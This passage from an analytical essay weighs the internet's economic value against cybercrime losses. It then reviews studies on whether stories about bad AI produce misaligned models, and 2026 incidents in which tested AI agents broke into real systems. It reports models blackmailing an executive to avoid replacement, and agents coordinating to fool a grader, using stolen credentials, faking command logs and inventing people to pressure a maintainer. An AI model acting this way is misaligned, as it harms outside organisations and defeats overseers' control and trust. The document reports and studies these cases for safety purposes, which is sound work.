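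The median in March was only $11.48 a month, and multiplying that by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year. A total does require the average, but the average depends on a small number of people with very high values, which is the same problem that makes surveys of cybercrime losses so unreliable. Here it also depends on where the researchers stopped. They fitted a curve in which the share of people who refuse an offer of *p* dollars is

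1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^*β*)

where *m* is the median and *β* describes how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. They then took the average only up to $500, the highest offer, which 12% of people refused. The published median and average imply that *β* is about 0.41. With that curve, a limit of $100 would have given an average of about $39, and a limit of $1,000 about $200. For any *β* below 1 the average keeps growing as the limit rises, so the choice of $500 largely determines the total.

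Brynjolfsson's surveys also give inconsistent results. His 2025 slides put the median value of ChatGPT alone at $25 a month, while the 2026 paper puts the median for all AI tools together at about $3 or less in July 2025. All AI tools together can't be worth less to a person than one of them. The samples differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

### When people value what does them no good

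In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested whether Facebook makes its users better off. They recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much each would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Half wanted $100 or more. The researchers randomly chose some of those who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

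Those people gained about an hour a day and spent much of it offline, for example with friends and family. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Their well-being, which the researchers measured with questions about feelings such as happiness and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations. That is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, but well-being would be expected to fall when people give up a service they would want $100 to go without.

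After four weeks off Facebook, people wanted up to 14% less money to leave again, so they had partly misjudged what life without it would be like. But they still wanted most of the original amount after trying it. They may have cared about things that happiness questions don't cover, such as following the news or hearing about a cousin's wedding. The experiment also couldn't include the people most attached to Facebook, because they had asked for too much money.

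Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a different reason to distrust willingness to accept. Someone who leaves Instagram while all their friends stay on it misses jokes, plans and invitations. The payment they demand has to make up for being left out, but they would not be left out if Instagram didn't exist. The usual question measures

value of being on it when others are on it − value of being off it when others are on it

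whereas the worth of the platform to a user is

value of being on it when others are on it − value of being off it when others are off it

In the 2023 version of the study, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that American college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed. The same students would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. If we set a world without TikTok at zero, being on it is worth −$28 and being the only one off it is worth −$87. A standard choice experiment measures the $59 difference between these, so it would show a large benefit from something its users would pay to be rid of. For Instagram, students wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $10 to have everyone leave.

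The result comes from college students, who may be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing, and it concerns two platforms that are mostly about other people. It also applies to some other services, such as WhatsApp. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that students in a Dutch laboratory wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, and the students said in interviews that they used it to coordinate with everyone they knew. If everyone had moved to a rival app on the same day, most of that value would presumably have moved with them. The result applies much less to maps, which work equally well whether or not your friends use them. Social media makes up only 1% of the $32,252 in the 2019 table, so a negative value for it would hardly change that total.

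Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski looked at the internet as a whole in *A multiverse analysis of the associations between internet use and well-being* (2024). They used Gallup surveys of about 2.4 million people in 168 countries between 2006 and 2021. Because researchers could reasonably analyse such data in many ways, they tried 33,792 combinations of measures, groups and adjustments. In 84.9% of them, people who had internet access or used the internet had significantly higher well-being. There were some exceptions. Notably, young women who had used the internet in the past week were less happy with the place where they lived.

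The study makes it hard to believe that internet access generally goes with misery. It can't show that access causes happiness, because people who can afford a connection differ from those who can't in ways that no survey fully records. The surveys also didn't measure how long people spent online or what they did there, so someone who reads a weather forecast once a week and someone who spends six hours a day on TikTok both count as users.

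### One country, one year

The United States in 2017 is the best case for comparing the gains and losses directly, because the 2019 choice experiments cover that year and most studies of the losses come from the decade before it. US GDP in 2017 was about $19.6 trillion.

Losses of 0.2% to 1% of GDP, including the cost of protection, come to between $39 billion and $196 billion.

The ranking of losses is a better basis for estimating the gains than the $17,530 figure for search, because it made people compare one thing with another. It put the value of a year of the entire internet between $1,000 and $5,000. Roughly 89% of the 252 million or so American adults used the internet, which is about 224 million people. A cautious value of $1,000 each gives a total of $224 billion, and a generous value of $5,000 each gives $1.12 trillion. The higher total is fairly close to the $1.29 trillion that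 the 2023 study found for ten services a few years later, but the doubts about that figure make the agreement less reassuring.

| | Low losses: $39 billion (0.2% of GDP) | High losses: $196 billion (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious gains: $224 billion (1.1% of GDP) | +$185 billion (0.9%) | +$28 billion (0.1%) |
| Generous gains: $1,120 billion (5.7%) | +$1,081 billion (5.5%) | +$924 billion (4.7%) |

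The gains exceed the losses in all four cases, but barely when a cautious estimate of gains is compared with a high estimate of losses. The break-even value is $875 per user a year ($73 a month) with the high estimate of losses and $174 a year with the low one.

The table somewhat understates the net benefit of computers, because it counts the losses of both businesses and consumers but the gains of consumers only. If a tenth of the 7% rise in output per hour was left after businesses had paid for their equipment, that alone would add about $100 billion a year to the gains. The table also counts some losses twice, because people who have had a card number stolen, or fear it, presumably already value the internet a little less.

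### What could reverse the sign

If the gains are estimated generously, the losses would have to be nearly six times the high estimate to outweigh them. RAND's simulation of cybercrime costs produces some losses that large, but they come from extreme combinations of assumptions.

With cautious gains, several plausible changes are enough:

- In a 2022 study of digital addiction, Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song attributed 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control. If 31% of the whole internet's value were equally doubtful, the cautious gains would fall to $155 billion, or $41 billion less than the high losses. However, few people look up bus times against their better judgement.
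- ITIF's *How Digital Services Boost Consumer Welfare* (2023), from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that free digital services were worth $106 billion, or 0.74% of GDP, in the years 2007 to 2011. The same share of GDP in 2017 would be $145 billion, which is again less than the high losses. But that estimate leaves out services people pay for, and smartphones were only beginning to spread.
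- If Lloyd's $1 trillion blackout happened once a decade, the high losses would average $296 billion a year, or $72 billion more than the cautious gains.
- The middle result of RAND's simulation, $242 billion for 2018, already exceeds the cautious gains without any of these changes.

The surplus is therefore likely but not certain. There would be a deficit only if we used the lowest value that the ranking allows, put losses near or above the top of their range, and left out everything businesses gained. Each of these assumptions is possible, but there's no good reason to think they are all true. The size of the surplus is much less certain than its existence, because changing the value per user from $1,000 to $5,000 changes the result by almost $900 billion, far more than the whole range of losses.

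Collective traps could weaken this conclusion more than any item in the list. If people value the internet mainly because everyone else has it, even $1,000 might overstate its worth. Much of daily life has moved online, so someone without a connection can hardly apply for a job or reach a bank whose branches have closed. Part of the $1,000 then compensates people for a disadvantage that the internet created. Nobody has run the TikTok experiment for the internet as a whole, and it's hard to see how anyone could make an offer to shut it down believable.

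### What a favourable total leaves open

A national surplus can hide large losses to particular people. The gains seem to be widely spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people in poorer areas valued Facebook about as much as people in richer ones, so it was worth more to them as a share of income. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that producers keep only about 2.2% of the value of innovations. But the losses are concentrated on people such as the patients whose operations London hospitals postponed after the Synnovis attack. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The millions of people who benefit from services such as free maps could have compensated those patients, but they did not.

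The comparison is also between computers as they are and no computers at all, a choice nobody faces. A hospital or a software company decides how much to spend on security, and the total surplus is irrelevant to that decision. If another $10 billion of protection would prevent $30 billion of losses, it's worth buying whether the internet is worth $200 billion or $2 trillion. Some protection, like changing the standard passwords at Los Alamos, costs almost nothing.

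The same applies to privacy. Summers, in *Facebook isn't free*, compared Facebook with an imaginary version that doesn't extract its users' data, and tried to measure what people lose by not having the better version. This is more useful to a regulator than comparing Facebook with nothing, because a company can provide a large surplus and still give its users a worse deal than they could have had.

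Finally, 2017 was only one year, and it had no blackout of the kind Lloyd's has modelled. Averaging over many years works reasonably well for such an event if the country recovers, because the good years can offset the bad one, but it works badly for a permanent loss. If each year brings a gain of $200 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that ends all later gains, nearly every yearly table will show a substantial surplus, and none will show how much was risked to get it.

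## Experiments on whether stories about bad AI produce bad AI

A machine would probably have to resist correction to cause the kind of permanent loss that doesn't show up in yearly totals. Researchers now test AI models for this behaviour, and some suspect that stories about rebellious machines have helped cause it.

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes film plots, science fiction and arguments about whether AI will turn on us. Developers then train the model with example conversations and rewards for good answers, so that it acts as a helpful and harmless assistant. This later training may not cover every situation. If a prompt tells the model that it is an AI and that somebody is about to switch it off, the model may continue the text like a story in which the AI resists. The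 AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on language models that are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared models trained on text that differed in what it said about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI by discarding about 9% of the documents. Others had ordinary text plus a small amount of artificial text, about 1% of the total in the main versions, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

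They scored the models on 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions with different wording and answer order. A model that answered at random would score about 50%.

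These are the results for the 2,671 questions that the team based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety:

| What the training text said about AI | Bad choices before safety training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 28% |
| Extra text on bad AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra text on bad AI, only at the end of pretraining | 74% | 43% |
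| Extra text on good AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Extra text on good AI, only at the end of pretraining | 1% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The differences between most of the models shrank after safety training but did not disappear.

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that text about bad AI does harm. Both scores are close to chance, and the two models did equally badly on 1,503 other questions, taken from a textbook. The 74% is much stronger evidence, because that model chose the bad action far more often than chance, including on the textbook questions. But after safety training, the model with bad examples throughout its pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

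The fall from 45% to 9% is large, partly because the team wrote the extra text to fit the test. For each of the 2,671 questions, it generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. But the score on the textbook questions also fell, from 40% to 6%, even though those questions had no matching documents, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

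It is less clear that stories in particular matter. The extra text included research papers, news reports and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction alone, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and it worked much less well. They think this may be because most of the words in a long story describe plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply an example from a gentle adventure to a high-stakes decision.

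Removing text about AI doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either. The filter's search terms included HAL 9000 and Skynet, but also the names of AI companies and ordinary technical terms such as "transformer". It also removed safety researchers' work, so some of the improvement from 45% to 31% may come from deleting serious warnings about AI rather than fiction. After safety training, deleting nearly all the text about AI made a difference of only about six percentage points.

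The researchers could afford to train each version only once. Their questions measure which action a model picks from a list, so a model that can send emails needs a different kind of test.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes such a test. A model plays "Alex", an AI that handles email at the fictional company Summit Bridge and has instructions to serve American interests. It finds emails showing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers made blackmail look like the only way to stop him. Colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive was out of reach.

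Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use at the time, and the 96% rate comes from a scenario that people had repeatedly adjusted to provoke blackmail.

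This is close to HAL's last step, in which the machine harms someone to avoid disconnection. Kyle was imaginary, but the email the model wrote would have been a real threat if he had existed.

### What the good stories changed

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later tried to find out why Claude did this. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. They then gave it ordinary chat training. A comparison model had the same chat training without the stories.

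The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less in Anthropic's tests. A much larger collection, which combined stories with documents discussing the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though some of that drop may be due to the documents. In a cleaner comparison, the team added about 12,000 stories to a set of other documents, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about AIs handling difficult conversations calmly.

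Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Stories can't fully explain that result either. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test. After that training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

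### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues think it unlikely that Anthropic's later training accidentally encouraged blackmail, because further training of that kind made their experimental models behave better. They mainly attribute the blackmail to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and had no examples of the model using tools such as email. They think Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining during the blackmail test.

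They add that it "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour from AIs. Their experiments support this hypothesis only indirectly.

In a test where the model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI some other name than when it called the AI Claude. This fits the idea that the model treats the prompt as the start of a drama and plays whichever character it is given. It also suggests that the effects of safety training had become tied to the name Claude. But the test doesn't show where the model learned how a villain behaves.

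The success of the good stories doesn't show this either, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Another of Anthropic's remedies contained no stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This cut average misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to roughly 1%, but it doesn't show that Claude had blackmailed Kyle because it had read too little good advice.

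The behaviour could also have come from stories about people. An affair, a ruthless boss and a deadline would fit an office thriller, and the internet has plenty of text about human blackmailers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that an AI can pick up habits from human characters. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short artificial stories without any AIs in them. In 100 of these, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who became rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%.

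In the same experiments, the model copied characters more readily if they resembled it, for example by being polite and helpful. If this also holds for ordinary fiction, soft-spoken HAL would be a worse influence than the Terminator. That is a guess, because the researchers used very short stories written for the experiments and added them after the model was finished.

Models can behave badly without being trained on extra stories about bad AI. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes models that Jan Betley and his colleagues trained to write insecure code, one of which then said that AIs should rule the world. It may have learned that idea from fiction during pretraining, but training on insecure code was enough to make it say so. Tice and colleagues trained their own models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. All the models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including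 the one whose earlier training data contained almost no text about AI.

Another result is some evidence against the view that Claude was only acting out a story. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real workplace. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. If it had only been playing a part, we might expect it to blackmail at least as often when it thought the situation was staged. This isn't decisive, since a model's stated reasoning may not match whatever produces its behaviour.

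The direct test would be to pretrain two large models on the same text, with fiction about hostile AI removed for one of them, and then run the blackmail test on both. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment. Without one, science fiction is a plausible contributor to the blackmail, but gaps in safety training are the better-supported part of the explanation.

### How the hypothesis became a headline

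Press reports often dropped the qualification. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes Anthropic's post on X, which began "We believe" and named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the source. The headline, which Slashdot took from TechCrunch, leaves out "We believe". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) also treats the cause as established at first, but later says that whether the explanation is complete is "harder to say". It adds that the fictional AIs in the new training stories faced the same kinds of situation as Claude had, which Kutasov and colleagues specifically deny. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more careful, attributing the claim to the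 company.

Anthropic is partly responsible, because the sentence in its post mentioned the internet but not the gaps in its own training. Anthropic was much more open about those gaps in its technical report.

### Whether later training can undo the stories

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most sceptical experiments so far, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples of the job in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

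When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. They conclude that there is too little public evidence to be confident that this kind of training solves the main difficulties of making powerful AI safe, but accept that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

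The result weakens both the hope that good stories will keep a model safe and the fear that bad ones will ruin it. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers was also easy to shift. With 2% of the examples favouring the charter, its profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later training, but the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

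### When a portrayal helps to bring about what it shows

The fourth question to ask about any film is whether the portrayal itself changed the outcome. With *WarGames* and the year 2000 bug, the issue was whether a warning had prevented harm. These experiments raise the opposite possibility, that a story about a dangerous machine makes real machines slightly more dangerous.

If AI systems can learn bad behaviour from stories, a film may deserve less credit when something in it comes true. Suppose an AI agent one day sabotages its own shutdown, as HAL did in *2001* (1968). If the agent had learned the behaviour partly from summaries of the film, the resemblance would be poor evidence that Kubrick and Clarke understood how computers would develop. The reason for the behaviour would also be different, because HAL acts to protect itself or its mission, while the agent would be imitating HAL.

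The harm would be just as real, so even people who think little of the films as predictions have reason to take them more seriously as influences. That isn't a good reason to stop making them. Friendly machines are about as common as villains in mainstream films, and in experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding text about well-behaved AI worked far better than deleting what was already there. Developers can add such text themselves, without asking screenwriters to change their plots.

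## AI agents in 2026 compared with the films

Kyle Johnson, the executive in the blackmail test, existed only in invented emails. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test acted against real organisations, and the testers published detailed accounts. The largest case is the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How the agents got to Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works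 for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to obtain a secret string, the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

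The attack developed in five steps:

1. Some of the tasks were impossible, because the known weakness didn't lead to the flag. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.
2. On 8 July some agents found that they could leave each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days.
3. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended weakness.
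4. They started looking for ways to fool the grader, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials (passwords and similar keys) that somebody had left exposed on the internet.
5. On 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part.

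OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night, so they didn't need to break in, even to cheat.

OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them were trying to learn about the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the grader, and roughly 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. They didn't check the sorting closely, and the two motives overlap. But the result fits the rest of their account, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

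The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied credentials, took some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also altered one private collection, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. The disclosed damage is small compared with NotPetya's.

### How long it took OpenAI to notice

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. Two days later an alarm flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

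There had been earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alarm led investigators to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server that carried their notes. Investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline.
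- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by the following day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the managers in charge of responding to incidents didn't understand in early July that the agents were communicating. The agents' misbehavior looked like a server fault, whereas the computer in *Colossus* announces that it is going to run the world.

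### Real targets taken for part of the exercise

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company went through 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had got into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude was told to break into a fictional network and that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

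Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
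- Claude Mythos 5 put a booby-trapped program in a public software library, and 15 real computers ran it. Early on, its reasoning said that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then argued itself back into the simulation, partly on the grounds that the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

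This is the closest match to *WarGames* in any of the disclosures. The film's computer can't tell a game from a war, and Claude mistook real companies for part of a game. The mistake also resembles the false alarm of November 1979, when a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Unlike the film's computer, Claude had an internet connection rather than missiles, and in some runs it did tell the real from the simulated. One model stopped as a result, but another did not.

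OpenAI's agents did not make this mistake about Hugging Face. They often noted in their reasoning that the company was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue."

The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. This time, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

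AISI reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the tests were very different. AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable by permitted means. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one agent. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agents thought the people they deceived were characters in a test.

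### The incidents and the films, feature by feature

| Feature | Example in film | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | Agents in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Colossus fires a missile to get its link back | Yes, and their reasoning often said so | Yes, mostly while treating the targets as simulated | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs |
| Coordination among machines | Colossus and Guardian join forces | Yes, about 700 in the attack | None reported | A little: later agents reused accounts that one had left behind |
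| Confusion of exercise with reality | The computer in *WarGames* | Not about Hugging Face, but they imagined a grader | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-preservation | HAL kills to avoid disconnection | Some did the opposite | None reported | No attempt to break out of the test machines |
| Hostility to people | Skynet attacks humanity | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it, but one agent deceived people |
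| Lasting control | Colossus sets up a dictatorship | No | No | No |

The agents most resembled those in the more extravagant films in how they coordinated. They called themselves a collective but were much less united than the Borg. They handed out assignments, vetoed each other's plans, complained when somebody ignored a request to hold off, and began signing messages after one agent impersonated another by mistake. A single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, so the board had something like managers but no central controller. One agent described the attack as malicious in its reasoning and refused to take part.

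Self-preservation is the part of the films that least matches what the agents did. To learn about the grader, some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent decided to go ahead. Many of these volunteers had little of their computing budget left, or had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they were giving up less than HAL would have. The incident is also a poor test of HAL's final step, since the agents weren't responding to a threat to switch them off. It shows only that machines can do many unauthorised things without any concern for their own survival.

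The agents showed little sign of hostility either. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents even kept to a few limits. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and another vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Both belonged to a group that was using stolen credentials at the time. This fits Kravtsev's observation that the machines in takeover films need no hatred if people set the task badly.

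The agents never gained lasting control. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. They kept their access longer inside OpenAI's own network, where staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Hugging Face ended the attack quickly, but most of the agents, including all the main organisers, had already stopped early on 12 July, apparently because an unrelated process ended their runs. Nobody knows how hard it would have been to lock them out a day earlier.

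### A long-predicted failure, or badly run tests

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation. Researchers had expected something like this for years. If developers reward a system for results, it may learn to get them in ways nobody intended, a problem called reward hacking. Access to other computers is also useful for many purposes.

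OpenAI found signs of this in its training records. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the software gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. Such tampering became more common as training went on. If these rewards are the cause, stories about HAL need not have played any part.

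The transcripts also support this view. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of their own commands. This happened only in small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the grader rather than people.

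These figures are not fully reliable. Three people had six days to review far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read it for them. They caught it making errors and favoring the agents, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their account may therefore be too favorable to the agents.

The case for blaming the tests is also strong. Of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents found each other through traces of their activity on a software server they all used. OpenAI later repeated the test and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100. IANS's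 *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's monitoring and management. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values.

According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. This seems unlikely, because Hugging Face reported a break-in before anyone had connected it with OpenAI, and AISI has no model to sell.

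Bad testing explains most of what happened at Anthropic, where the instructions were false and the model had some reason to believe them. It explains much less of the Hugging Face incident. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness, and the agents spent days trying to get round that rule. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the incident either. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 had a task that no model has solved, but only 1,200 used the board. Many of the others may have run out of budget before they found it, because agents with more time to work were more likely to join. In AISI's tests, too, agents went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

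The two explanations are compatible. Careless testing gave the agents a motive and a way out, and their training made them likely to take it. OpenAI seems to accept both. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and it also promises better security.

The incident doesn't fit neatly into the categories of malfunction, misuse and takeover. It wasn't misuse, because nobody directed the attack, and it wasn't a takeover, because the agents gained no lasting control. Malfunction is the closest, but the agents made plans and recruited other agents, unlike the faulty chip that wrote twos at NORAD in 1980.

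### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It is now adding further layers of security around its tests so that one flaw no longer lets an agent out. It is also increasing its monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its search. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training.

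AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert. Its testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and they are introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. They will also check that each task has a permitted solution. NORAD made similar changes after its false alarms.

Better containment makes it harder for agents to get out, but it doesn't change what they do when they find a gap. To change that, developers need to know which parts of training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a company's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Fortune notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to look only at a short period around it. Their remit didn't cover how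 the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that point comes from OpenAI alone.

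## What past fears can and cannot say about present ones

Even after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, many people still expect the alarm about AI to pass, as alarms about novels, radio and comic books did. They have some good evidence, because several of those earlier alarms had almost no basis.

### The case for discounting another alarm

Adam Thierer, the critic of gloomy science fiction, had already made this case at length nine years before that essay. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, uses "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially when young people use it. He gives these examples, among others:

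- In 1995 a researcher reported that 83.5% of images online were pornographic. *Time* put the subject on its cover, and Congress soon passed a law against indecent material on the internet. Other researchers had discredited the study within weeks.
- In 2006 politicians feared that strangers would find children to abduct through MySpace, and 410 members of the House voted to keep social networks out of schools and libraries. A government study had found that only 115 of about 150,200 child abductions were the kind parents feared most, in which a stranger carries the child off.
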